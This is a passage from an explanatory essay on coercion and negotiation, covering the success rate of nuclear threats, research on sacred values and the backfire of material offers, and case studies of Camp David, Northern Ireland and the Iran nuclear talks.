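Three of the ten threats succeeded (30%), but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Japan also differs from the other cases because the United States had just destroyed a city with an atomic bomb. Two of the other nine threats succeeded, and both made limited demands. China only had to resume talks, which Sechser and Fuhrmann call a "feeble" victory. The Soviet Union gave up missiles it had just installed and got promises in return.

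A threat can seem to have worked when the outcome had another cause. During the Suez crisis, the Soviet Union was bluffing when it threatened Britain and France, which withdrew mainly because of American financial and diplomatic pressure. Khrushchev nevertheless believed that his threat had worked, and two years later he issued his first ultimatum over Berlin.

Downes and Glaser think a nuclear threat is most likely to work when it is a surprise. A government that expects one can stay out of the dispute, so those that enter anyway tend to be determined. Japan did not know that the atomic bomb existed. Khrushchev had expected to finish installing his missiles before the Americans noticed, and so avoid a nuclear crisis. In the dispute over Berlin, everyone knew about the weapons from the start. The theory fits these cases, but Downes and Glaser developed it with them in mind, and ten threats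 are too few to test it properly.

### Why strong states' threats fail

In Sechser's dataset, states usually threaten much weaker opponents, which have the most to fear from a war, yet many of these threats fail.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a small state may resist a demand it could easily meet, because giving in may show a powerful neighbour that it will give in again. Suppose a small state would lose 50 in a war and 20 by meeting the demand, and resisting carries a 60% risk of war. It would lose 30 on average by resisting, so it should concede. But if conceding would lead to a second demand of the same size, it would lose 40 in total by giving in, so it should resist.

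The strong state could in principle solve the problem by asking for less or offering something in return. But it has to know how much the target worries about its own reputation, and Sechser argues that challengers often offer too little because they don't know this. McManus gave a similar reason for thinking that a reputation for madness helps weak states more than strong ones. In both arguments, the target will give in only if it believes that no more demands will follow.

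Sechser and Fuhrmann add that nuclear-armed states often have little at stake in the disputes where they make threats, and usually have enough conventional forces to do without nuclear weapons. Target states can see this, so they may find nuclear threats the least believable.

### Bullying and reciprocating

Russell Leng and Hugh Wheeler studied whole patterns of bargaining, rather than single threats, in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (1979). They coded the sequence of moves in 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century. Some states bullied, answering anything short of full compliance with a more severe threat. Others reciprocated, answering threats with threats and concessions with concessions, and sometimes making a cooperative move first. Others appeased, or tried one approach after another.

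Bullying tended to end in war unless the other side appeased the bully. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat, especially against a bully.

Paul Huth reached a similar conclusion in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), which covers 58 cases from 1885 onwards in which a state tried to protect another from an attacker. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of them. Huth sorted defenders' diplomacy into bullying, conciliatory and "firm-but-flexible", in which the defender refused to give up its main interests but offered compromises on other matters. Firm-but-flexible diplomacy made success more likely, as did matching the attacker's military moves without exceeding them. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had either backed down or refused to compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker.

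Both studies depend on labels that researchers assigned once the outcome was known. A government has more occasions to escalate in a dispute that is heading for war, so it may look like a bully because the talks are failing. To count a case, Huth also had to judge that the attacker would have attacked if nobody had resisted. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein re-examined a similar list that Huth had compiled with Bruce Russett and rejected most of its cases, often because they saw no evidence that the supposed attacker meant to attack. If they are right, some defenders got credit for preventing wars that nobody had planned.

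### What survives the selection problem

These tallies don't measure how often pressure works across all disputes, because the easiest opponents may give way before anyone makes a threat. Suppose a strong state wants something from 100 weaker ones. Sixty give it up quietly. The strong state publicly threatens the other 40, and 10 of them give in. It got what it wanted in 70 cases, but a dataset of threats would show 10 successes in 40.

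Downes and Glaser doubt that many nuclear successes are missing for this reason. A government would not expect a nuclear threat over a small matter, historians would notice if it gave up something large, and it could usually wait to see whether the threat came before conceding. They also accept that the record can overstate how often threats succeed, if states hold back threats they expect to fail.

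However, the relevant figure for a leader already in a standoff is 10 in 40. Opponents who would have given in quietly have already done so, and the one who is left probably has strong reasons to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20% and Downes and Glaser's 30% are reasonable guides to what to expect from a public threat against an opponent who has already refused, but poor estimates of what power achieves in general.

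Laboratory experiments also support reciprocating. In them, soft negotiators did best economically when they matched the other side's concessions. The stakes are tiny, but experimenters assign the strategies, so the result cannot be explained by negotiators choosing their own disputes, as states do.

Records that officials made during a crisis are free of hindsight because no one yet knew how it would end. They are no basis for a success rate, but they can show what moved a government. On October 22, 1962, before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership decided that it would not let the crisis lead to war. Three days later it settled on a promise that would allow it to withdraw. Shared risk moved Khrushchev, and he had terms on which he could retreat. In his own ultimatums over Berlin, by contrast, he had asked the Western powers to abandon a city they had promised to defend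 and had offered them little in exchange.

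## What happens in experiments when a demand is held sacred?

A government may refuse to give up a city because it fears looking weak or losing a military base, and a good enough offer could in principle make up for either. Some of its citizens may refuse because they think no one should trade the city for anything. Psychologists call this kind of commitment a sacred value, whether or not it is religious.

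### Offers that give offence

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members won't compare it with ordinary goods, let alone trade it for them. Exchanging money for something sacred, such as a vote or a child, is a taboo trade-off. Paying a cleaner is a routine trade-off, and choosing which of two dying patients gets the only available liver is a tragic one, because a life is at stake either way. The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes a milder, everyday taboo from a New Yorker cartoon, in which a dinner guest hands his host $20, the amount he had meant to spend on wine. The host can spend the money however he likes, but most people would think the guest rude.

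Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups to judge routine and taboo trade-offs, and measured their moral outrage on a seven-point scale. Outrage averaged 4.5 for taboo trade-offs and 2.7 for routine ones. Libertarians, who think adults should be free to make almost any bargain, barely objected to the taboo ones, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.5 when the director chose Johnny at once, but 3.4 when he chose Johnny after long thought. Other participants read that he had to choose between two dying boys, and they judged him less harshly if he took his time. A negotiator may therefore anger his own side by bringing them a cash offer for something sacred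 to discuss, even if he means to refuse it.

Raising an offer can backfire when a demand is sacred, unlike when the seller just wants a high price. If a woman wants at least $6,500 for her car, a buyer who raises his bid to $6,600 gets it, and a raise that still falls short does no harm. If she refuses to sell because the car was her father's and she holds it sacred, a higher bid may only make her angrier.

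### Three versions of a peace deal

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this idea by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises, but some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. By this test, 46% of the settlers held the land sacred, and 54% of the students held sacred both Jerusalem and the right of return, which is the refugees' claim to go back to their former homes inside Israel. About 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

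The researchers ran two experiments in each group. They randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical deal: a basic compromise, the same compromise plus a material benefit, or the same compromise plus a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows one experiment from each group.

| Participants | Basic deal, with two states | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
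|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
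| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

In the other three experiments, Ginges and colleagues asked people to recognise the other side's historic rights, and in two of those the material benefit was a life free of violence instead of money. The researchers designed the symbolic concessions so that the other side gave up something sacred without improving the deal in practice. Under the settlers' basic deal, for example, Israel already took in no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return did not change that number.

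Participants reported their anger and disgust at the deal, and how much support they expected on their own side for violent opposition to it. Among students and settlers, the material benefit reduced both reactions in those who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased both in those who did, which psychologists call the backfire effect. In these two groups, a difference this large between participants who held the issue sacred and those who did not would arise by chance less than once in a hundred samples. Refugees who held the issue sacred reacted in the same way.

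Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people who held the issue sacred. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 48%, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 75%, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack by 48%. If 30% of a group reacted intensely to the basic deal, a 48% cut in the odds would reduce that to about 18%, and a 75% cut to about 10%.

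The results on violence are weaker than those on anger. The fall in settlers' average support for violence was only borderline significant, and Ginges and colleagues report no such fall among the students. Participants also did not think that a symbolic concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so they were probably not treating it as evidence of good faith. Ginges and colleagues had predicted the effect because they expected people to mind a sacrifice less when the other side makes a similar one. Less extreme opposition to a deal does not mean that people would accept it.

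A government usually has to persuade a population in which only some people hold the issue sacred. Let s be their share. Suppose a payment lowers opposition by a among everyone else and raises it by b among them. The payment reduces opposition overall only if

(1 − s)a > sb

Among the settlers, the share who held the land sacred (s) was 0.46, so a payment would have to soften the others at least 0.85 times as much as it hardened that group. Among the refugees, s was about 0.8, so a payment would have to soften the others about four times as much.

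### Does the effect repeat?

*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) lists further examples of the backfire effect from disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia, a mosque site and Kashmir in India, and Iran's nuclear programme. At least one member of the 2007 team worked on each example, so the effect still needs testing by independent researchers.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online, mostly men with degrees, for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. In one experiment, 1,418 of them read a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Fourteen percent held nuclear energy sacred, meaning they thought Iran should not give it up no matter how great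 the benefits. Among these people, adding money or a threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither addition affected the other participants' responses.

This suggests that threats over a sacred value can fail in the same way as bribes. But Dehghani and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of money and sanctions, so they combined the two for their main tests. Even then, the fall in approval was barely significant (p = 0.04, one-tailed), though the evidence for a rise in expected anger was stronger (p = 0.013).

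The other 579 participants read the same deals about nuclear weapons, and the backfire effect did not appear, even among the 75 (13%) who held the weapons programme sacred. Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iranians connected nuclear energy more closely than weapons with national value and religious duty. However, 75 people are too few to detect a modest effect, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference in how people reacted to the two programmes. The result may mean that some values people declare sacred don't produce a backfire, or only that the sample was small.

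Sheikh and colleagues note that in their earlier work, offering Palestinians material benefits in exchange for the right of return backfired even among those who had not called it sacred. People may resent being offered payment for something their community holds sacred, even if they would consider trading it themselves.

Sheikh and colleagues call people who hold the central issues of a conflict sacred "devoted actors". In their studies, devoted actors were harder to influence with reminders of what other Palestinians or Israelis felt, and they overlooked opportunities to escape the conflict themselves. Past and expected future events in the conflict also felt closer in time to them. That could strengthen their bargaining position, because someone who feels victory is near has less reason to settle now.

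Their survey of 1,200 Palestinians also shows how readily people call values sacred. Palestinian rights over Jerusalem were sacred to 86%, control of Palestine's borders and airspace to 84%, and fairness to others to 86%. When participants ranked eight values by importance, those they held sacred ranked on average only half a place above the rest. People can evidently hold many values sacred and still consider some more important than others.

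### Imagined deals

The main limitation of these surveys is that the deals were hypothetical, so participants could angrily reject $1,000 a year without giving up real money. The other side also made no further offers, so the surveys can't show whether people who hold land sacred end up with more of it. They are better evidence of which offers would provoke resistance, especially since the settlers and refugees had far more at stake than the students in most laboratory studies.

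### How far protected values bend

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on protected values, which people say they would not trade for any benefit. In one, participants judged acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species, then tried to think of benefits that would justify some of them. Among people who reconsidered half of the acts, the share of those acts they called unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48% to 34%. For the acts they did not reconsider, the share stayed at about 46%.

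In another experiment, participants imagined being president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes they had said they would protect. In 66% of cases, they did not call it wrong to sacrifice either programme. A third experiment was about genetically engineered wheat. People who said the wheat was unacceptable if it carried any risk of harm still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it less than 8% of the time.

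Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", but participants kept most of theirs when asked for a counterexample. When they did think of a benefit that would justify giving one up, it was usually more of the same thing, such as saving other species by sacrificing one. People who refuse money for a sacred value may still give up part of it to protect the rest.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives the example that people are more willing to sell organs for transplants when told that this is the only way to save lives.

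### When people can afford their principles

A pseudo-sacred value is one that its holder calls untradeable but trades when the offer is good enough or the need is great enough. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) looked for this behaviour by having 212 business students negotiate an invented dispute face to face. In each pair, one student represented a lumber company and the other a Native American tribe. The company wanted to cut down four groves of trees on land the tribe held sacred.

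Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, while others outlined their approach. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. In some pairs, both students believed they had a 25% chance of losing there, which gave them a strong alternative to a deal. In the rest, both believed the chance was 75%.

| Outside options | Impasses after an essay on principles | Impasses after an ordinary outline |
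|---|---|---|
| Strong | 21% | 4% |
| Weak | 0% | 8% |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically reliable, and it comes from about five failed negotiations compared with one, so the percentages are rough.

Students who wrote essays about principles did not win better terms. Tenbrunsel and colleagues converted both sides' results to dollars and valued each impasse at the expected value of going to court. Among pairs with strong outside options, those who had written about principles earned a combined average of $5.20 million, compared with $5.57 million for the others. An impasse was worth $4.0 million to such a pair, so the pairs who reached a deal must have averaged about $5.5 million if they had written about principles and $5.6 million if they had not. Most of the gap therefore came from failed talks. With strong options, students who had written about principles also liked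 their opponents less and found them less credible.

Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have good alternatives to a deal. But the researchers also suggest that people with weak alternatives may see an impasse as a greater threat to the value than a concession. A tribe with a weak case was likely to lose all four groves in court, so it could protect some of them by making a deal. Giving up some groves to save others is closer to a tragic trade-off than to selling something sacred.

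The students were also playing roles in a negotiation class and may not have cared much about the groves. Those with stronger environmental views behaved much like the rest. Both members of each pair had equally strong or weak alternatives to a deal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the side with the sacred claim has a strong one.

### Telling a sacred value from a bluff

Someone who calls an issue non-negotiable may mean it, may believe it but give way under pressure, or may be bluffing to get a better price. Baron and Leshner warn that people almost expect exaggeration at the start of a negotiation. Their experiments suggest asking whether a small or unlikely violation would be acceptable, or what should happen if the value conflicts with another one. A pseudo-sacred value may give way under such questions or when its holder's outside options get worse.

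Offering more money could expose a bluff. A man who calls his land sacred only to raise the price has to accept a high offer eventually or lose the money he was bluffing to get. But if he is sincere, the offer may offend him and make a deal harder. An apology or a gesture of recognition is a safer first test. It should matter to a sincere person and mean little to someone who only wants cash.

None of these experiments tried such tests on bluffers, and some bluffers would pass. For example, a government might falsely call a city sacred because it wants to keep the city, not sell it for more. That government can refuse money and welcome an apology, just as a sincere one would.

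### Bargaining over values

Other studies compare negotiations over values with negotiations over interests. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs negotiate about either resources or values. Pairs who negotiated about values generally reached lower combined outcomes than pairs who negotiated about resources.

In *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like*, Schuster, Majer and Trötschel (2020) studied people whose values differ without being opposed. They compared negotiators pursuing personal values with negotiators pursuing practical benefits. In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) made the same comparison among 253 people who negotiated online with a simulated counterpart. Those pursuing values felt worse about the negotiation, even when the objective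 outcome was the same, and had less respect for their counterpart as a person of equal worth. Neither difference appeared among people who had first done an exercise that encouraged them to look for solutions that suited both sides.

Preparation can also improve the deals themselves. In Harinck and Druckman's experiment, some negotiators first thought positively about the other side, an exercise called affirmation. Among pairs who did this, those in the value conflict got better joint outcomes than those in the resource conflict. Harinck and Druckman's follow-up, *Values and interests*, combined affirmation with mediation. Joint outcomes were best when the affirmation was implicit and the mediator was directive.

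## When did refusing to compromise on sacred claims win, and when did talks collapse?

Unlike students bargaining over values in an experiment, a leader who declares a claim non-negotiable has followers who may hold him to it and opponents who may fight him over it. The table compares four negotiations in which at least one side called a claim beyond compromise.

| Negotiation | Declared non-negotiable | If the talks failed | Result |
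|---|---|---|---|
| Camp David, 1978 | Israel's hold on the West Bank and its settlements in Sinai | Israel would keep both territories but have no peace with Egypt | Egypt got Sinai back; Israel kept the West Bank |
| Camp David, 2000 | Sovereignty over Jerusalem's holiest site, for both sides | Israel would keep control of the site; the Palestinians would stay under occupation | No agreement |
| Northern Ireland, 1998–2007 | The IRA's weapons; unionists' refusal to govern with its allies | The IRA would keep its weapons; London would govern | The IRA disarmed and the parties shared power |
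| Iran, 2003–2015 | Enriching uranium in Iran | Iran would go on enriching, under sanctions and at risk of attack | Limited enrichment under inspection |

### Sinai for the West Bank

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt and the West Bank from Jordan in 1967. In 1977, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, broke a taboo by flying to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament. He called that mission "truly sacred" in his autobiography, which Atran and Axelrod (2008) quote in *Reframing Sacred Values*. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, for thirteen days.

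Begin considered the West Bank part of the biblical Land of Israel and would not give up Israel's claim to it. Sinai had no such status, but he had also refused to remove the Israeli settlements there, and had said he would retire to one. Sadat demanded all of Sinai back, without settlements, and threatened to leave. Begin gave way after Ariel Sharon, the minister most closely associated with the settlements, told him by telephone that he would support removing them. Begin then left the decision to parliament, which approved it 84 to 19, so he never had to order the removal on his own authority.

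Begin's concessions on the West Bank were mostly a matter of wording. In the accords, he agreed to "full autonomy" for its inhabitants and recognised the "legitimate rights of the Palestinian people". Carter acknowledged in a letter to him that Begin would read "Palestinian people" as "Palestinian Arabs" and "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". The talks on autonomy failed and Israel built many more settlements in the West Bank, but the peace with Egypt has lasted.

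Begin's firmness worked largely because Sadat wanted Sinai more than he wanted concessions on the West Bank. The Palestinians, who lost the most from the deal, were not at Camp David. Sadat also suffered for the deal, as the Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979 and Egyptian Islamists assassinated him in 1981.

### Jerusalem, July 2000

In July 2000, President Bill Clinton invited Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to the same retreat. The hardest issue was a walled compound in Jerusalem's Old City. Jews call it the Temple Mount and revere it as the site of the biblical Temples. Muslims call it al-Haram al-Sharif, and it contains the al-Aqsa mosque.

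Lehrs (2013), in *Peace Talks on Jerusalem*, reconstructed the bargaining from memoirs, interviews and diplomatic papers. Before the summit, Barak had told his negotiators to avoid the subject of Jerusalem, and they left that section of their draft agreement blank. Clinton's envoy, Dennis Ross, thought this made progress difficult, because the Palestinians would not make concessions on other issues until they knew what they would get in Jerusalem.

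In 1978 the Americans kept control of a single draft and revised it more than 20 times. At the start of the 2000 summit, however, Barak reacted so angrily to the first American draft that Clinton had it shredded. According to the American diplomat Martin Indyk, the Israelis later admitted that the anger was a bargaining tactic and that they had never imagined it would make the Americans discard the draft.

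On July 15 Barak said he would walk out if the Americans proposed Palestinian sovereignty anywhere in Jerusalem. By July 18 he had let Clinton offer this in the outer Arab neighbourhoods and the Muslim and Christian quarters of the Old City. The Palestinians would also be custodians of the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, but Israel would keep sovereignty over it. Arafat had already accepted Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall and the Jewish Quarter, and his negotiators now accepted it over the Jewish neighbourhoods Israel had built in East Jerusalem since 1967. But he insisted on full Palestinian sovereignty over the Haram and turned the offer down.

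Negotiators then tried to split sovereignty over the compound. One proposal gave the Palestinians "custodial" sovereignty and Israel "residual" sovereignty. Another gave the Palestinians the surface and Israel the ground beneath. After the summit, some suggested that sovereignty should belong to God. Arafat replied that God was sovereign everywhere, "even in the White House".

Israel had meanwhile demanded a place for Jews to pray on the compound, a religious demand it had never made before in these negotiations. Barak hoped this would win religious parties over to a deal, according to Indyk, but it made a deal harder to reach. Arafat saw the demand as a plan to undermine Muslim control and warned of an Islamic revolution. Akram Hanieh, a member of Arafat's delegation, complained that secular Israelis had suddenly adopted a religious position that even some rabbis avoided.

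### Three explanations for the failure

The summit ended on July 25 without a deal, and the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, broke out two months later. In *An Interview with Ehud Barak* (The New York Review of Books, 2002), Barak blamed Arafat, saying he "did not negotiate at all". According to Barak, Arafat kept refusing offers without making any of his own because he wanted to collect concessions and did not accept Israel's right to exist.

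In *Camp David*, Robert Malley, who was on Clinton's team, and Hussein Agha, who was close to the Palestinian negotiators, spread the blame more widely. They point out that Barak had put off promised withdrawals and prisoner releases so he could present every concession in one final package. Arafat took the delay as a sign that he would never get the withdrawals or releases. He had asked for more time to prepare, and went to the summit "intent more on surviving than on benefiting from it". Ross (2001), in a reply also titled *Camp David*, thought this account correct in many respects, but objected that it left out Arafat's mistakes.

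The Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri (2000) thought it was a mistake to seek a final end to the conflict when the two sides might have reached a more limited agreement.

Lehrs's account of the bargaining supports part of Barak's complaint. Aaron Miller, another American negotiator, called the Palestinians' tactics "hyper-passive". But the Palestinians accepted Israeli sovereignty over places they had claimed, so Arafat did negotiate. Miller also admits that the Americans took Arafat's demands for "a contrivance, a negotiating tactic". He now considers that a serious mistake. It is uncertain how much of the failure Jerusalem explains. Most participants considered it decisive, but Dan Meridor, a member of the Israeli delegation, thought the main obstacle was the Palestinian refugees' claim to return.

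### What holding out brought Arafat

Arafat's refusal was followed by better offers. In December 2000 Clinton proposed Palestinian sovereignty over all the Arab neighbourhoods of East Jerusalem and the Haram, with Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall. The proposed Palestinian share of the West Bank rose from about 92% to about 95%. Israel's cabinet voted ten to two to accept the proposals as a basis for further talks. Palestinian officials say Arafat accepted them too, but Barak says his answer had so many reservations that it amounted to a refusal. Clinton left office in January, and Barak lost an election to Sharon in February.

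In terms of the expected-payoff rule, a deal had become more valuable but far less likely. Arafat was left with his outside option, which the fighting had made much worse. His refusal alone doesn't explain the better offers, because the violence also put pressure on Israel to improve them.

Shortly before Clinton's proposals, Israel's foreign minister, Shlomo Ben-Ami, had tried a symbolic exchange on his own initiative. The Palestinians would get sovereignty over the compound, and in return they would promise not to dig there and say this was because the place was sacred to Jews. They agreed not to dig but refused to give that reason, offering instead to cite the site's importance to believers of all religions. Symbolic concessions had worked in the survey experiments, but Ben-Ami's attempt shows that they can be hard to obtain, because the giver has to say something that contradicts his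 own side's beliefs.

### Guns and government in Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 was meant to end thirty years of violence between nationalists, who want a united Ireland, and unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom. It provided for a shared government. The parties also promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The largest nationalist paramilitary group, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), announced within weeks that it would not disarm. Many of its members thought giving up weapons meant surrender.

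David Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party kept Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, out of office until December 1999 under the slogan "no guns, no government". Ten weeks later the British government suspended the new administration because the IRA had not begun to disarm. In May 2000 the IRA offered to put its weapons "completely and verifiably beyond use", a phrase that allowed it to disarm without handing anything to the British. It first put weapons beyond use in October 2001, after Trimble had resigned in protest and the September 11 attacks had made Americans less tolerant of armed groups.

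Voters rewarded the parties that had been least willing to compromise. Between the 1998 and 2007 elections, Trimble's party fell from 28 seats to 18, while Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionists, who had opposed the agreement, rose from 20 to 36. Sinn Féin rose from 18 to 28 and overtook the more moderate nationalists.

The two hardline parties nearly reached a deal in December 2004. Paisley demanded photographs of the IRA destroying its weapons and had said it should wear "sackcloth and ashes". The IRA called the demand humiliating and refused. In September 2005 international inspectors confirmed that the IRA had disarmed. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister witnessed the disarmament, but there were no photographs. In May 2007 Paisley took office alongside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander.

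Both sides gained something by refusing to compromise. Unionists got the IRA to disarm, which the agreement had not guaranteed. The IRA kept its weapons while its prisoners went free and Sinn Féin took seats in government, and it never had to surrender those weapons to Britain. Both sides lost years of self-government as a result, including the whole period from October 2002 to May 2007. Unionists could accept this more easily because the alternative was direct rule from London. Direct rule became less attractive to them in 2006, when the British and Irish governments warned that they would work more closely together on Northern Ireland's affairs if the parties did not agree.

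### Iran's centrifuges

Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, if taken much further, in a bomb. Iran claimed the right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to enrich uranium. In 2003, while inspectors were investigating sites it had hidden, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment but insisted the suspension was voluntary and temporary.

In March 2005 Iran proposed a phased plan that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Europeans and the United States wanted it to give up enrichment altogether. Iran resumed enriching in 2006. The United Nations Security Council ordered it to stop and then imposed sanctions, and the United States and Europe later added their own. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half.

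That year, American officials indicated in secret talks in Oman that they could consider limited enrichment. Under the interim agreement of November 2013, a final deal would include a "mutually defined" enrichment programme. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the world had recognised their right to enrich, while the American secretary of state, John Kerry, told Americans that it had not. The final agreement of 2015 let Iran operate 5,060 centrifuges and enrich to 3.67%, far below the level needed for a bomb. In return, the other powers lifted most of the nuclear sanctions.

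After years of economic damage, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment but kept the principle that it could enrich. The Western demand for no enrichment at all did badly. The agreement left Iran operating more centrifuges than in the first phase of the 2005 plan, though later phases would have allowed many more. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and the dispute over enrichment eventually led to the American bombing described above.

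### Can anyone divide a sacred place?

The political scientist Ron Hassner thinks the failure over the Temple Mount stemmed from the nature of sacred sites. In summaries of his work on holy places, he argues that, unlike other land, they cannot be divided because of how believers experience them. He thinks religious groups can share minor shrines, but that coexistence "is only possible where it matters the least".

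Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that territory becomes indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it. A politician may call land sacred to win votes or pressure an opponent, without wanting an endless conflict. But the language appeals to some groups and alienates others. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard writes that such language can "trap actors into bargaining positions" in which they can no longer recognise the other side's claim as legitimate.

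Jerusalem is one of Goddard's main examples. In *Jerusalem, Indivisible* (2009), she notes that when Israel annexed the eastern part of the city in 1967, it was willing to divide religious and even political authority there. Over the following decades, politicians on both the left and the right promised never to divide the city, and a 1980 law declared it "complete and united".

These theories have different implications for a leader who calls a hill sacred to get a better border. If Hassner is right and believers already revere the hill, the leader has brought them into the dispute and may need religious authorities to approve any settlement. If nobody reveres it, he should find the claim easier to drop. If Goddard is right, he could be trapped even if nobody revered the hill before, because he has built his support on the claim and his rivals can outbid him by repeating it. His best chance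 is to settle early or to choose words that leave room for a deal.

Either way, the tactic is riskier than the bet Schelling's house buyer made. The buyer could still buy at his stated limit, but a leader who calls the whole hill sacred may be unable to accept even the border he wanted.

Israel's conduct in 2000 doesn't fully fit either theory. Barak had promised to keep Jerusalem undivided, yet he offered to divide it within days of the subject coming up. The political scientist Ian Lustick concludes that the campaign to make an undivided Jerusalem unquestionable had failed. That suggests leaders can escape the trap Goddard describes, at least over neighbourhoods. The compound was much harder to divide, as Hassner would expect, but by December Israel's cabinet had accepted a plan to divide it too as a basis for talks. Israeli voters never voted on the plan, so nobody knows whether Barak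 could have carried it out.

### How leaders let a claim bend

In February and March 2007, Atran and Axelrod asked Israeli and Palestinian leaders about hypothetical deals like those in the backfire experiments. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return for refugees. When they added large-scale American aid, he refused more emphatically, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". When they proposed an Israeli apology instead, he said yes, but "only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

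The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would consider a Palestinian state on the 1967 borders if Hamas and the other main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He answered "OK, but", and asked for changes to Palestinian textbooks and for a border that would keep Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. For both men, a symbolic concession would open talks about material issues without settling them. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would have signed, since a leader loses nothing by telling researchers that money can't buy his people.

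Atran and Axelrod also describe cases in which leaders settled. In 1951 Israel badly needed money but refused to ask West Germany directly for compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. The two sides negotiated the wording in advance, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer delivered it in parliament, and talks on reparations followed. In 1945 the United States let Japan's emperor keep his title, although it had demanded unconditional surrender. Downes and Glaser count that surrender as a success for a nuclear threat, but it also included a concession on something the Japanese held sacred.

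In both cases, leaders kept the principle but changed what it required. Atran and Axelrod suggest other ways, such as moving a goal into the indefinite future or giving priority to another sacred value. They also recommend ambiguity, which helped in three of the four negotiations compared here. Begin had his letter about the word "Palestinian", the IRA put its weapons "beyond use", and Rouhani and Kerry gave opposite readings of the same text.

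A gesture can fail if the other side doubts it. In 2000, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but added that unelected people still controlled the country's army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told Atran and Axelrod that Iran's leaders heard this as a call for a coup. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate their advice and did not count how often such gestures fail.

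### What the four negotiations have in common

In the three negotiations that produced a deal, the side with the sacred claim kept some version of it and gave up something its opponent badly wanted. Begin gave up Sinai, the IRA gave up its weapons but kept its goal of a united Ireland, and Iran gave up most of its centrifuges. At Camp David in 2000, both sides wanted sovereignty over the same compound, and neither could offer anything the other valued more. Holding out was also easier for those who could accept failed talks, as Begin could while Israel held the West Bank.

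Other explanations fit just as well. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jerusalem, the uncompromisable* (2000) pointed out that Begin and Sadat had enough support at home to make their final concessions, while Barak and Arafat could not count on a majority. Clinton also had only six months left in office, whereas the parties in Northern Ireland had nine years.

Four famous cases chosen for their different outcomes cannot show how often refusing to compromise succeeds. Whether each case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. Northern Ireland would have looked like a failure in December 2004, and Iran looked like a success in 2015.

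## Does it pay to send a tough representative, human or AI?

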